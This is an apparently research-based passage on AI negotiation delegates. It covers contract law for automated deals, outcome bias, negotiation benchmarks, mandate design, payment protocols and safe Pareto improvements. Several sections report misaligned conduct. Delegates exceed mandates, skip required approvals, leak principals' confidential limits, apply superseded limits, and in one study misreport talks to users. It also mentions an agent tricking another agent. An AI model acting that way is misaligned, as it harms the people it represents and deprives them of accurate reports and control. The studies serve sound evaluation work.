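The rule supports the moral argument that a bad result alone doesn't prove wrongdoing, but it rests more on respect for the directors' role than on shareholders' consent, since shareholders usually haven't approved the particular gamble. The rule also doesn't protect disloyalty. Full disclosure matters again when shareholders approve a disloyal act. Open Casebook's *Stockholder Ratification Doctrine* says that informed and uncoerced approval can in effect cleanse such an act. The rule was made for directors, so a provider of AI delegates can't assume that a court would extend it to software.

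### Unexpected deals by an AI delegate

In July 2024 UNCITRAL, the United Nations body that works on international trade law, adopted a Model Law on Automated Contracting, and the UN General Assembly recommended it to governments that December. The text and its official guide (UNCITRAL, 2025) treat an automated system as a tool with no will of its own. Unless the parties have agreed on another procedure, the Model Law attributes the system's actions to the person who uses it to take them, and it doesn't excuse that person merely because the outcome was unexpected. The guide starts from the principle that a business using such a system bears the risk of the system's actions.

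An optional provision, Article 8, softens this. The other side can't rely on an action if the user couldn't reasonably have expected it and the other side knew, or should have known, that she didn't expect it. Suppose a seller's AI delegate malfunctions and sells her $200 bicycle for $15. She couldn't reasonably have expected that, and the buyer should have realised that something was wrong, so she can reject the sale. If the AI instead ignores her $200 minimum and sells for $150, the buyer probably has no reason to suspect a mistake, and she has to honour the deal. But if the buyer's own agent tricked hers into a low price, the buyer could hardly claim not to have known.

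The guide reports a suggestion that an action is unexpected if the user would have refused the contract, or insisted on fundamentally different terms, had she known about the action beforehand. This test resembles the question of whether the manufacturer's manager would have approved the policy without an exception for sole suppliers. In the moral argument, whether a failure fell outside what a principal approved depends on her and her delegate, but under Article 8, whether she can escape a contract also depends on what the buyer had reason to think.

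A model law has no force until a country enacts it, and UNCITRAL's (2026) table of enactments, in the version dated 1 September 2026, has no column for this one. Other bodies are building on the same ideas. The Cambridge International Law Journal describes a 2025 Commonwealth Model Law on Digital Trade that covers automated contracting. According to Slaw's *Commonwealth Model Law on Digital Trade*, that law aims to make UNCITRAL's newer model laws easier to adopt. Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner (2026) have drafted standard terms for contracts between businesses in *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions*. The European Law Institute had not approved the terms as of their May version.

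Article 8 won't help a seller whose AI delegate walked away from a good offer, even in a country that enacts it. The article stops the other side from relying on an unexpected action, and a buyer who has left isn't relying on anything. The Model Law leaves claims against the provider to other law, so the seller's remedy for an impasse she never approved depends on national law and her contract with the provider, including any limits on liability she accepted.

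## How to tell bad luck from a bad policy or bad execution

When a buyer leaves without the bicycle, the seller can't tell from that result alone what went wrong. She approved the hard policy expecting one buyer in three to refuse, and he may have been one of them. Fewer buyers may be able to pay $200 than she thought, which would make the policy worse than it looked when she approved it. Or the delegate may not have followed the policy. What she can fairly ask of the delegate's provider depends on which of these happened.

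### What a record of results can show

Suppose the seller was told that the hard policy fails with one buyer in three. She thinks the true rate is equally likely to be that or one in two, the rate at which the hard policy stops being better than the flexible one. A single failure raises the probability of the higher rate only from 50% to 60%.

She can learn more from ten sales. If the buyers decide independently and each has a one-in-three chance of refusing, seven or more will refuse only 2% of the time. A seller who initially thought the two rates equally likely and then saw exactly seven refusals would put the probability of the higher rate at 88%.

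Ten sales are still too few to reveal most policies that are only somewhat worse than promised. If half of buyers refuse, the chance of seven or more refusals in ten is 17%, so a seller who waits for seven before objecting will overlook the problem five times in six.

To plan a better test, she has to decide how often she can tolerate being wrong. Suppose she is willing to condemn a sound policy 5% of the time and wants to catch the bad one 80% of the time. If p₀ is the promised failure rate and p₁ the worse one, the usual approximation for the number of negotiations she needs is

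n = [(1.645√(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.842√(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₁ − p₀)]²

Telling a failure rate of one third from one half takes about 52 negotiations, and an exact calculation gives a few more. Most people will never conduct that many comparable negotiations. Smaller differences take far more to detect, about 320 negotiations for telling one third from 40%.

A provider can reach these numbers quickly by pooling its users' results. If users each test their own record, some will raise false alarms, because among 1,000 users with ten sales each, about 20 will see seven or more failures even if the policy works as promised. The calculations also assume that failures are independent, so they don't apply if the buyers share a maximum.

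Counting failures is even less useful when the failure is a rare disaster, such as the manufacturer's one-in-a-thousand chance of walking away from its only supplier. The company would need about 3,000 negotiations without a disaster to be 95% confident that the rate was below one in a thousand.

However, a single result can be conclusive if the approved policy could not have produced it. If the policy was a firm $200 and the delegate sells the bicycle for $150, the seller knows from that one sale that it disobeyed her. Checking what the delegate did can therefore reveal bad execution after one negotiation, even when it might still be in doubt after looking at 52 results.

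### Why people misjudge decisions that turn out badly

Knowing that a negotiation failed makes it hard for a principal to judge the delegate's conduct fairly. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, asked 20 students to rate the thinking behind 15 medical decisions, from 3 for clearly correct to −3 for incorrect and inexcusable. In one case, a physician performs an operation that would relieve a man's chest pain and add five years to his life expectancy but kills 8% of patients. The students gave the decision an average of 0.85 when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died. They had all the relevant facts that the physician had, so the man's death was no evidence of how good the decision was. Across the paper's experiments, people were also less willing to let someone decide on their behalf after a bad result.

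In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023), Aiyer, Kam and colleagues repeated the heart case in a preregistered study of 692 people, each of whom saw only one version. Participants rated the decision 1.78 on average after a success and 0.68 after a failure. Even among the 44 people who said the outcome shouldn't count, ratings were higher after a success.

After a failure, people also judged a physician more harshly than a patient who had made the same choice for himself (0.45 against 0.90), though after a success they rated the two about the same. If this holds in negotiation, a principal will blame a delegate for a lost gamble that she would have forgiven in herself. A single medical scenario can't show how large the effect is elsewhere, but *Refinement of Outcome Bias Measurement in the Parental Decision-Making Context* found it in all four dilemmas it tested.

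Baron and Hershey accept that a judge can reasonably use results to guess what the decision maker knew, or to learn about the odds from a series of similar decisions. But when the judge already knows the odds, the result adds nothing, which is a reason to score a delegate's conduct separately from its results.

### A benchmark that scores results and conduct

Microsoft's *SocialReasoning-Bench*, published in May 2026, does this for AI delegates in two tasks. In the calendar task, the delegate arranges a meeting for its user. It has a score from 0 to 1 for how much the user likes each time slot, and the other side's preferences are the exact reverse. In the marketplace task, the delegate buys a product from a seller whose opening price is always more than the user would pay. A deal is always possible in both tasks. Another AI model, Gemini 3 Flash, plays the other side and makes the first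 proposal. The talks last at most ten rounds.

Outcome optimality is the share of the available value that the delegate wins for its user. The best possible agreement for the user scores 1 and the worst scores 0. *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* (Hua, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives formulas for its adapted versions of the tasks. If a buyer would pay at most b and the seller would take no less than s, a purchase at price p scores (b − p)/(b − s). With limits of $150 and $100, for example, a price of $120 scores 0.6. A meeting scores (v − v_min)/(v_max − v_min), where v is the chosen slot's value to the user, and v_min and v_max are the lowest and highest values among the slots that both sides have free. If those slots are worth 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9, the middle one scores 0.43. Hua and colleagues give zero for no agreement.

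The benchmark's due diligence score measures conduct by comparing each of the delegate's choices with what a fixed "reasonable agent" would have done in the same situation. The reasonable agent gathers relevant information before acting, opens with a position that favours its user, and concedes only after exhausting better options. The score is the share of the delegate's choices that match, so a delegate that matches on six out of eight scores 0.75.

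Microsoft then sorts each negotiation into one of four categories, counting a score of 0.5 or more as high. A delegate is "robust" if both scores are high and "negligent" if both are low. It is "lucky" if it gets a good outcome without due diligence, and "ineffective" if it is diligent but gets a poor outcome.

| Model | Calendar | Marketplace |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | Robust in 63% of tasks | Negligent in 95% |
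| GPT-5.4 | Robust in more than half | Ineffective in about 90% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Robust in more than half | Ineffective in about 90% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Robust in 90% | Ineffective in about 90% |

All four models completed nearly all their tasks, but in the marketplace they gave almost the whole gain to the seller. GPT-4.1 generally didn't push back, while the other three bargained properly and did little better. These two failures need different remedies, but someone who saw only the prices could not have told them apart. Telling the delegate to consult every source and press for the best outcome raised GPT-5.4's outcome scores by 0.21 in the calendar task and 0.12 in the marketplace, but barely changed GPT-4.1's.

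The calendar results are less impressive than the word "robust" suggests. Microsoft reports that calendar outcomes averaged below the midpoint. If that is true of Gemini 3 Flash, its good outcomes averaged at most about 0.56, just above the cut-off.

### Scoring a delegate against the policy its principal approved

The reasonable agent follows one policy, but a principal may have approved a different one. Suppose the bicycle seller approved a firm price of $200, and the delegate held to it and lost the $150 buyer. The reasonable agent would have conceded once its better options ran out, so the delegate would lose marks for diligence even though it did exactly what she had approved. It would also get zero for the outcome if the benchmark scored impasses as Hua and colleagues do.

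Outcome optimality would also rank her two policies in the wrong order. The flexible policy's price of $150 captures all of the available gain from the $150 buyer, half from the $200 buyer and a third from the $250 buyer, for an average score of 0.61. The hard policy captures none, all and two thirds from the same buyers, for an average of 0.56, although it earns her $16.67 more per sale. The score weights every negotiation equally, so losing a possible gain of $50 counts as much as losing one of $150.

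To find out whether the delegate carried out her policy, the seller should compare the delegate's choice at every decision point with that policy. In *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization*, Helzner (2026) argues more generally for judging decisions by a stated standard, because results depend partly on luck. Helzner's measure runs from random choice to perfect maximisation of expected utility, and it separates how consistently someone chooses from what they believe and want. But Helzner found that a realistic number of choices reveals little about a decision maker's beliefs and values. The seller should therefore state hers beforehand, so that an auditor does not have to infer them from the delegate's choices.

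If she only told the delegate to "negotiate hard", there may be no single right move to compare its choices with. A general standard of competence like Microsoft's is a sensible substitute, though it won't suit everyone. Microsoft acknowledges that its benchmark treats all counterparties alike, and that pressing a senior executive too hard over a meeting time could damage a valuable relationship.

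The percentage of choices that match the policy can also hide a costly departure. A delegate that follows the policy nine times and then breaks it by selling the bicycle for $90 still scores 0.9. An auditor should list each departure and estimate what it cost.

According to *Running benchmarks*, Microsoft's documentation for the software, a language model evaluates each task, and by default it is the same model that plays the agents. An auditor who wants an independent evaluation has to choose a different model as the judge.

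### Why the share of deals is a poor measure

Anyone can count how often a delegate closes a deal without knowing either side's limits, but that count is an incomplete measure of how well the delegate negotiates. *Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested how much it leaves out with a benchmark called TERMS-Bench, in which 13 language models bargained over a price with a computer program. The program's limit, urgency and stance were known to the researchers but hidden from the models. Each model faced the same 1,800 negotiations, and in a third of them no deal could benefit both sides.

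The benchmark measures how many of the possible deals a model closes and what share of the gain it takes when it closes one. Multiplying the two gives its overall share. Separate scores cover deals it closes in the impossible cases, rules it breaks and wrong guesses it makes about the other side.

| Delegate | Possible deals closed | Share of gain per deal | Overall share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99.3% | 0.699 | 0.694 |
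| GLM-5.1 | 95.1% | 0.721 | 0.686 |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro | 99.9% | 0.523 | 0.522 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 52.2% | 0.363 | 0.189 |
| Simple program | 99.9% | 0.387 | 0.387 |

The simple program moves 30% of the remaining distance to its limit with every offer. It closed as many deals as any language model but earned only slightly more than half as much as the best one. GLM-5.1 closed fewer deals than any other model except GPT-4o-mini but ranked second overall. The models almost never agreed to a deal in the impossible cases.

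To find the cause of poor results, Zhang and colleagues also told some models the other side's hidden characteristics. With that information, Claude Opus 4.7 matched the best possible policy against the program, so its shortfall had come from not knowing whom it was facing. GPT-4o-mini still fell far short, mainly because it acted poorly on what it knew, which is a fault in the delegate and not bad luck.

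In an April 2026 study, Bergemann and colleagues measured models' deal rates, their shares of the gain, and deals that left one side worse off than no deal. The models made binding offers through software commands separate from their messages, so a price mentioned in a message couldn't be mistaken for an offer. Among sellers, Gemini 2.5 Pro closed the smallest share of possible deals, 91.7%, but took 72.6% of the gain from the deals it closed. GPT-4.1 closed 95.2% and took 57.7%. Multiplying each model's two figures puts Gemini 2.5 Pro ahead, 66.6% to 54.9%. The deal rate isn't always misleading, though, since OpenAI's o3, the study's strongest model, led on both measures.

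Bergemann and colleagues also included 200 products for which no price would suit both sides. As a seller, GPT-4.1 agreed to a loss in 2.3% of those negotiations, and in 11.5% of those with o3 as the buyer. Counting deals would score these losses as successes. *Faithful Delegates?* (2026) found that models ranked similarly by deal rate and by a stricter measure of faithful service, but that 48% of the agreements breached at least one duty to the principal.

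### An audit of the delegate's record

A useful audit begins before the negotiation, when the principal or the provider writes down the policy precisely enough for someone else to tell whether a given offer or refusal complies with it. They also record which model the delegate uses, how often they expect the policy to fail, how much they expect it to gain on average, how bad the worst losses could be, and what these forecasts assume about the other side. They should also decide in advance how many failures would prompt a review, because anyone who sets that threshold after seeing the results can choose it to fit the verdict they want.

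During the talks, the software logs every offer the delegate makes, receives or refuses, along with what the delegate knew at the time. Refused offers show which deals were available. The log should come from the negotiation system, not the delegate's summary, because the agents in Pan and colleagues' experiments sometimes misreported the talks to their users.

Next, the auditor compares the delegate's conduct with the policy, and then counts failures. Suppose seven of the seller's ten buyers refused. If the log shows that the delegate quoted every buyer a firm $200, it followed the policy. Seven or more refusals would happen only 2% of the time if the forecast were right, which is reason to suspect that it was wrong.

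If the log shows a firm $230 every time, the delegate disobeyed the policy. Only buyers with a maximum of $250 would pay that much, so about two in three should refuse, and the seven refusals give her no reason to doubt the forecast. On the original odds, half of those who refused $230 could have paid $200. The seven refusals therefore cost her an average of $350 in lost sales, while the three sales brought in an extra $90. Her best estimate is that the delegate's disobedience cost her $260.

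Next, the auditor runs the delegate many times in simulation with its original instructions. If it still asks $230, the fault probably lies in the model or in how the seller worded her instructions. If it asks $200, something in the real talks may have caused the higher ask. The auditor can also test alternative policies against the same simulated buyers, as Zhang and colleagues did with their models, so that no policy faces easier buyers.

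Finally, the auditor compares the failure rate and the losses with the forecast separately, because a delegate can fail as often as expected but lose far more than expected each time. It also helps to separate value that the delegate hands to the other side from value that it destroys, for example through delay. Liang and Xu do this using the theoretically expected outcome of their bargaining game. A seller's delegate hands value to the buyer when it sells too cheaply and destroys value when it loses a possible sale.

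| Did the delegate follow the policy? | Do results match the forecast? | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The failures were bad luck |
| Yes | No | The forecast was wrong, or the market has changed |
| No | Yes | Bad execution that the results don't reveal |
| No | No | Bad execution, and possibly a bad policy too |

When there have been only a few negotiations, a "yes" in the second column means only that the results are not surprising enough to reject the forecast. The first column doesn't have this problem, because the auditor can check every logged decision.

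### When simulated counterparts mislead

A simulation can't test the assumptions that went into it. If the auditor gives a third of the simulated buyers a maximum of $150, a firm price of $200 will fail about a third of the time, whatever real buyers would do. Replaying an actual negotiation has a similar limit, because once the simulated delegate makes an offer that the real one didn't, nobody knows how the real buyer would have answered.

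Scores also depend heavily on the opponent. In Bergemann and colleagues' study, o3 as a seller took 88.4% of the gain against Gemini 2.5 Flash but 67.7% against a copy of itself. GPT-4.1's outcome score was close to zero in Microsoft's marketplace task but 0.804 in Hua and colleagues' adapted version, which had a different setup. A principal who had seen only one of those scores would have badly misjudged how well GPT-4.1 would bargain for her.

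Using a program as the counterpart, as Zhang and colleagues did, makes results easier to explain but not necessarily more realistic. Their best possible policy is best only against that program. When they replaced its invented prices with ones based on Amazon products, the ranking of 11 models stayed much the same, with a correlation of 0.90. This suggests that the ranking doesn't depend much on the invented prices, but it could still depend on how the program bargains, which they didn't change.

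All 13 models took a smaller share of the gain when the program's messages contained genuine hints about its stance, apparently because friendly messages led them to concede too much and pressure disrupted their bargaining. A simulation with bland messages could therefore make a delegate look firmer than it would be with a talkative buyer.

Simulation is more reliable for checking whether a delegate follows its instructions than for predicting how often the delegate will fail. The failure rate has to be measured in real negotiations, which can also be used to correct the simulator. If half of real buyers refuse to pay $200 but only a third of simulated buyers do, the auditor should adjust the simulated buyers before using them to judge another policy.

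## Arrangements that combine a standing policy with approval of particular deals

A principal doesn't have to choose between approving a policy and approving every deal. She can settle the ordinary cases in advance and have the delegate refer the rest to her. The bicycle seller might give her delegate this mandate:

- Accept any offer of $200 or more.
- Never accept less than $110.
- Phone me about any offer in between, and before you end the talks.
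- After three failed sales, lower the price to $150.
- This mandate ends on Sunday.

Each of these terms protects her from a different mistake, and most of them weaken her position if buyers find out about them.

### What each term protects and what it costs

The first term is an automatic acceptance threshold. It lets the delegate close a good sale while the seller is asleep, so a buyer in a hurry doesn't leave before she answers. In return, she gives up the chance of a better price. A buyer who would pay $250 but knows the threshold is $200 will offer $200, which is also what he would pay under the hard policy. But if she lowers the threshold to $150 to avoid phone calls, and buyers find out, her average gain will be $50, the same as under the flexible policy.

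The absolute limit of $110 protects her from a sale at a loss, even if the buyer confuses or tricks the delegate. It doesn't weaken her bargaining position while it stays secret, but a buyer who learns it can offer $110 and wait. The limit can also block a good sale if her circumstances change. Once she knows she is moving abroad, selling for $100 would gain her $80, but a delegate that can't reach her has to refuse.

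She decides on offers between the two figures herself and can use facts that the delegate doesn't have. But if buyers know that she approves everything in this range, they have no reason to offer more than $110, and her average gain falls to $10. Even a buyer who knows nothing about the mandate can infer that an offer isn't below her limit when the delegate says it has to ask, because the delegate would have refused a lower offer outright. Consulting her before the talks begin reveals nothing to the buyer. In Pan and colleagues' experiments, guidance given only at the start produced at least half of the gain from full involvement.

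Requiring the delegate to consult her before walking away protects her from losing a deal by mistake, as when the delegate takes a counteroffer for a final refusal. For a hard bargainer it is also the most expensive term, because buyers who expect the call to bring a lower price have a reason to refuse the first price.

She can reduce that cost by making the referral depend on something buyers can't cause by refusing. The manufacturer's manager, for example, could require a call only before the delegate walks away from a sole supplier, so the delegate can still leave any other supplier without asking. The sole supplier may get better terms, but those cost far less than an idle factory.

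A cap on failures looks like cheap insurance, but its value depends on why the sales fail. Suppose the seller has ten bicycles, and the delegate asks a firm $200 until three buyers have refused, then $150 for the rest. If the buyers are independent and her odds are right, the cap has these effects:

| Policy for ten sales | Average total gain | Lowest possible total | Chance of less than $500 |
|---|---|---|---|
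| Hard, no cap | $667 | $0 | 7.7% |
| Hard until three failures | $629 | $350 | 21% |
| Flexible | $500 | $500 | 0% |

The cap costs her $38 on average and nearly triples her chance of earning less than the flexible policy would have earned. Three early refusals are only bad luck here, and the cap makes her give up the better policy when she needs it to catch up. The cap works much better if the refusals are a sign that something is wrong. If all ten buyers have the same maximum, the capped policy averages $783, compared with $667 without the cap, and its worst total is $350 instead of $0.

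Once refusals reach the cap, the lower price should start with the next buyer. If the delegate offers it to the buyer whose refusal reached the cap, anyone who knows how many refusals there have been has a reason to refuse. A customer who buys from the delegate every month has a reason to refuse either way, because refusing now can lower the price of later purchases.

An expiry date on the policy stops the delegate from acting on wishes the principal no longer has. But if the other side knows the date and expects the principal to take over afterwards on softer terms, they can wait, which weakens her position. If it is clear that she will instead withdraw the bicycle from sale on Sunday, the date puts pressure on the buyer.

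### How AI delegates handle such a mandate

*Faithful Delegates?* tests whether AI delegates keep to mandates of this kind. Its benchmark, SovereignNegotiation-Bench, contains 252 situations, such as claiming a refund, disputing a hospital bill or selling something to another person. Each situation comes in seven versions that differ in the other side's tactics, for a total of 1,764 scenarios.

The delegate knows the figure at which it may accept without asking and the limit below which it must never go. Between the two, it needs the user's approval. In each of up to ten turns, it can negotiate, share a document, ask the user, end the talks or escalate. Escalating means taking the dispute further within the opposing institution, not going back to the user.

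A simple program plays the user and approves any offer that meets her current limit. In 30% of scenarios, it tightens that limit on the third turn. In 10% of scenarios, no acceptable deal exists, and the delegate should leave without one. Another program plays the other side. It makes concessions by a fixed rule and improves its offers in response to good evidence or escalation. If the delegate reveals the user's limit, it offers exactly that amount and doesn't change its offer again.

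A negotiation counts as a "faithful success" if the delegate reaches the right outcome without breaking the limit, skipping a required approval or revealing confidential information, including the limit. The main test used 1,435 scenarios and 17 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The table gives results for five of the models and for a careful program that followed fixed rules.

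| Delegate | Faithful success | Agreed below the limit | Skipped a required approval | Revealed the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful program | 92% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 75% | 1% | 10% | 2% |
| Granite-4.2-30B | 40% | 1% | 2% | 48% |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 25% | 6% | 23% | 32% |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 7% | 26% | 9% | 2% |
| Nemotron-3.5-30B-A3B | 6% | 3% | 20% | 80% |

Most models seldom agreed to terms below the limit, but 16 of the 17 revealed the limit more often than they broke it. Of the agreements that delegates reached after the user tightened her limit during the talks, 13% met only the old one. A principal who revises a mandate partway through therefore can't assume that the delegate will apply the new version.

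The careful program captured 70% of the gain available to a faithful delegate, but adding one sentence that disclosed the limit cut this to zero. This loss is close to a worst case, because the opposing program exploits a known limit more aggressively than current language models usually do.

Software can enforce some of the mandate. A guard that blocked Qwen3.5-9B from taking binding steps without authority prevented nearly all unauthorised agreements. The model's rate of faithful success didn't rise significantly, because it kept revealing secrets in its messages, which the guard didn't check. Another benchmark's stricter instructions reduced breaches but cut the share of negotiations that ended in a deal from 59% to 26%.

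The benchmark measures how well a delegate obeys a mandate, but not how much the mandate weakens its bargaining. In the test, asking the user takes one turn, she always approves an offer that meets her limit, and the other side draws no conclusions from the delay. The delegate may also end the talks without asking. The test leaves out the leading commercial models, which may follow a mandate more reliably.

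### Advance authority in the Agent Payments Protocol

In the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), someone other than the delegate does the checking. The current specification, *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, uses two kinds of signed mandate. A Checkout Mandate covers what the agent may buy, and a Payment Mandate covers how it may pay. Each can be open, with conditions such as the permitted sellers, items and budget, or closed, for a particular purchase at a set price.

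If the user is present, she sees the final cart and approves the closed mandates herself. If she is away, she signs open mandates beforehand, and the agent later signs the closed ones. The merchant then checks the cart against the conditions in the open Checkout Mandate, and the company that supplies the payment credentials checks the Payment Mandate. Ordinary code must do both checks, because a language model might allow an exception.

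AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* gives "buy these shoes for me when the price drops below $100" as a typical task. Before leaving the agent to shop, the user has to confirm its description of what it will buy. If the merchant can't tell whether a cart meets her conditions, it can return an error that brings her back to approve the purchase. The specification also recommends giving the authorization the shortest expiry time that lets the agent finish, which is an hour in one of the documentation's examples.

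These rules help keep the merchant from seeing the user's budget during bargaining. The merchant receives the Checkout Mandate, while the budget is in the Payment Mandate, which goes to the payment companies. A merchant that processes its own payments might still see the budget, but only after signing the cart at an agreed price. It could use that knowledge the next time the same user's agent comes to buy.

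AP2 has no equivalent of referral before a walkaway. Developers can define new kinds of condition, but conditions on carts don't cover a deal that never reached the checkout. A user who wants to approve walkaways has to arrange that with the agent's provider.

The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) is still changing. Glenbrook's *We're Donating Agent Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance* quotes Google, which created AP2, as saying that version 0.2 introduced payments made while the user is away. Google's donation of the protocol to the FIDO Alliance, an industry association for authentication standards, was confirmed on April 28, 2026, according to PPC Land's *FIDO Alliance forms working groups to lock down AI agent payments* (2026). The alliance is now developing specifications for agents' purchases.

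Large companies already need to give negotiators authority in advance. PYMNTS's *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can’t* (2026) reports that Walmart, Maersk and Vodafone use AI negotiators to make binding deals with suppliers, at a volume no human team could manage.

### Making a clash less costly without making it more likely

Each principal sets its own mandate, so two firm delegates can still demand incompatible terms. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* describes the same risk for AI systems that can lock in their demands.

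The principals can sometimes agree beforehand to soften the result of such a clash, but delegates may then clash more often because clashes do less harm. In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) found a way to avoid this in some games. In their example, two countries both want a desert containing oil. Each country appoints a delegate, who can demand the desert or refrain, and can do either with or without an army.

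Each country is better off with an army whatever the other does, so both delegates will raise one. If both then demand the desert, they fight a war and each country gets −3. If only one demands it, that country gets 2 and the other gets 0. If neither does, each gets 1.

The two countries could instead forbid armies and tell their delegates to treat a clash between unarmed demands as if it were worth −3 to each side, although it is actually harmless and worth 1 to each. The delegates still face the same choice with the same numbers, so they should make the same demands as before. If those demands clash, two unarmed leaders disagree in the desert instead of fighting a war.

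Oesterheld and Conitzer call this a safe Pareto improvement. Let Π(Γ) be the outcome when the delegates play a game Γ, and let u give the principals' real payoffs. A modified game Γˢ is a safe Pareto improvement on Γ if, with certainty, u(Π(Γˢ)) ≥ u(Π(Γ)) for every principal. Establishing this does not require knowing how the delegates would have played or how likely a war was.

Oesterheld and Conitzer have to assume that a delegate never chooses an option when another would be better whatever the other side does. They also have to assume that delegates play two games the same way if the games differ only in the names of the options and the scale of each player's payoffs. Each country must also make its instructions conditional on the other's. Otherwise, one could send an army against an unarmed rival and gain 5, while the rival lost 5.

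### The $100 game with a softer clash

In the $100 game, a firm delegate gets $60 against a flexible one but nothing against another firm one, and each principal averages $48 in the mixed equilibrium. Suppose the principals can still make a deal after two firm delegates clash, but delay and fees use up $40, leaving them $30 each. The principals agree in advance to make this deal if a clash occurs, and tell their delegates to bargain as though a clash still paid nothing.

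If the delegates follow that instruction, they clash 4% of the time, as before. The agreement adds 4% of $30 to each principal's average, raising it from $48 to $49.20. All the other results stay the same.

If the delegates respond to the real payoffs instead, the agreement backfires. When the other side is firm with probability p, a firm delegate now earns 60(1 − p) + 30p on average and a flexible one earns 50(1 − p) + 40p. These are equal when p is 0.5, so each delegate is firm half the time, a quarter of negotiations end in a clash, and each principal's average falls to $45.

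| Each principal's payoff after a clash | Average if delegates ignore it | How often each is firm if they respond | Average if they respond |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $48.00 | 20% | $48 |
| $30 | $49.20 | 50% | $45 |
| $40 | $49.60 | 100% | $40 |
| $50 | $50.00 | 100% | $50 |

When delegates respond, the agreement raises the average only if each principal gets more than $48 after a clash. The principals can test this before they sign by simulating their delegates with the new instructions and measuring how often each is firm. If each delegate is independently firm with probability p and a clash pays each principal $30, each principal averages 50 − 20p² dollars, which is above $48 when p is below about 32%.

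The principals also need protection from each other. If one delegate follows its instructions and is firm 20% of the time, the other principal can secretly tell her delegate to always be firm. She then averages $54, while the principal who kept the agreement averages $38. A company could give a human delegate a contract that pays nothing for a clash, and show it to the other side. If the delegate is an AI, the other side would have to see the AI's instructions and trust that the model follows them.

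The bicycle seller can't fix her failed sales this way if the buyer bargains for himself. A safe improvement would require him to bargain as if a refusal would end the talks, and he has no reason to do that if he expects a lower offer to follow.

### Programs that renegotiate

*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2025) examines whether principals would choose such arrangements when they do have beliefs about how the other side will play. In the paper's model, each principal submits a computer program, and the programs can read each other's code before acting.

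Suppose two AI assistants are arranging a meeting between their principals. Slot 1 is worth 3 to the first principal and 1 to the second, slot 2 is worth 1 to the first and 3 to the second, and slot 3 is worth 1 to each. If the assistants choose different slots, the meeting doesn't happen and neither principal gets anything. Each principal might expect the other to give way, and both assistants would then insist on their own principal's favourite slot.

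A renegotiation program contains an ordinary bargaining program as its default. It first computes the outcome if the two defaults played each other. If that outcome is wasteful and both renegotiation programs propose the same improvement, they adopt it. Otherwise they play their defaults. In the example, if the defaults would fail to arrange a meeting, both programs might propose slot 3 instead.

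DiGiovanni and colleagues showed that principals always prefer some program of this kind if they expect no punishment for being willing to renegotiate, and if they choose renegotiation when it makes no difference to their expected payoff. An outcome is efficient if it can't be improved for one side without hurting the other. Under similar assumptions, each principal is willing to renegotiate at least as far as the lowest payoff she could get in any efficient outcome. In the meeting example, that payoff is 1 for each. Accepting it in place of a failed meeting doesn't weaken her position, because every efficient outcome would have given her at least that much.

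In the $100 game, the efficient results pay each principal $40, $50 or $60, so each is guaranteed at least $40. Her average may still fall. As the table shows, principals who respond to a $40 clash by always sending firm delegates end up with $40 each, although they would have averaged $48 without renegotiation. The guarantee also depends on which deals are possible. If the delegates could divide the $100 in any way, one efficient result would give a principal nothing, so the guarantee would be worthless.

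The model also makes the strong assumption that each side can read the other's program exactly and recognise a renegotiation program. Companies that keep their AI delegates' instructions secret don't meet that condition.

### Promises that outsiders can check afterwards

In *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025) looked for safe improvements that don't require anyone to see inside a delegate. They studied promises that an observer can check from the parties' actions, so that a court can enforce them or breaking them can damage a reputation. Such promises also work for people who bargain for themselves.

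The simplest arrangement is a promise not to use certain options, which Sauerberg and Oesterheld call disarmament. Finding a safe promise can be hard because deciding whether one exists in a given game is NP-complete, so no known method is fast for all large games.

A second method is a "token game". Suppose two countries dispute a sea passage, and each would by default claim part of it through either diplomacy or its navy. If both use diplomacy, each gets 2. If only one uses its navy, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. If both use their navies, they go to war and each gets −10. In the token game, the countries first agree on a lottery over real actions for each possible pair of choices. Each then writes "navy" or "diplomacy" on a piece of paper, they reveal their choices together, and they carry out the lottery for that pair.

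If one country writes "navy" and the other "diplomacy", the lottery gives them expected payoffs of 5 and 2 instead of 5 and 0. The real actions this lottery can select include claims to the whole passage, which neither country would have made by default. If both write "diplomacy", each has an expected payoff of 3.2 instead of 2, and if both write "navy", they face a lottery between war and joint control instead of certain war. The lotteries turn a payoff of v into an expected payoff of 0.6v + 2, so each country faces the same strategic choice as before and should write down what it would otherwise have done.

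The third method requires the parties to prove what they would have done by default. If all of them can do so and can commit together, a safe improvement exists whenever default play could end wastefully. In the $100 game, two principals who could prove that their delegates would both have been firm could replace the clash with an even split. Such proof is difficult because a principal who would have been flexible gains by pretending to have been firm.

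### How widely these improvements apply

Some games allow little safe improvement. In the $100 game, three of the four results already share out the full $100, so no agreement can improve any of them for both principals. A plain token game has to keep those results unchanged, and it can then preserve the strategic structure only by leaving the clash unchanged too. Letting the principals pay each other or destroy money doesn't help.

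*Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) offers a solution that does work here. The principals sell an outsider a contract promising that, if their delegates clash, they will make a deal over the remaining $60 and hand over all of it. A clash therefore still earns the principals nothing, so their delegates have no new reason to be firm. An outsider who expects clashes 4% of the time should be willing to pay up to $2.40 for the contract. At that price, each principal gets half, and her average rises to $49.20, the same as when the delegates obeyed an instruction to ignore the softer clash.

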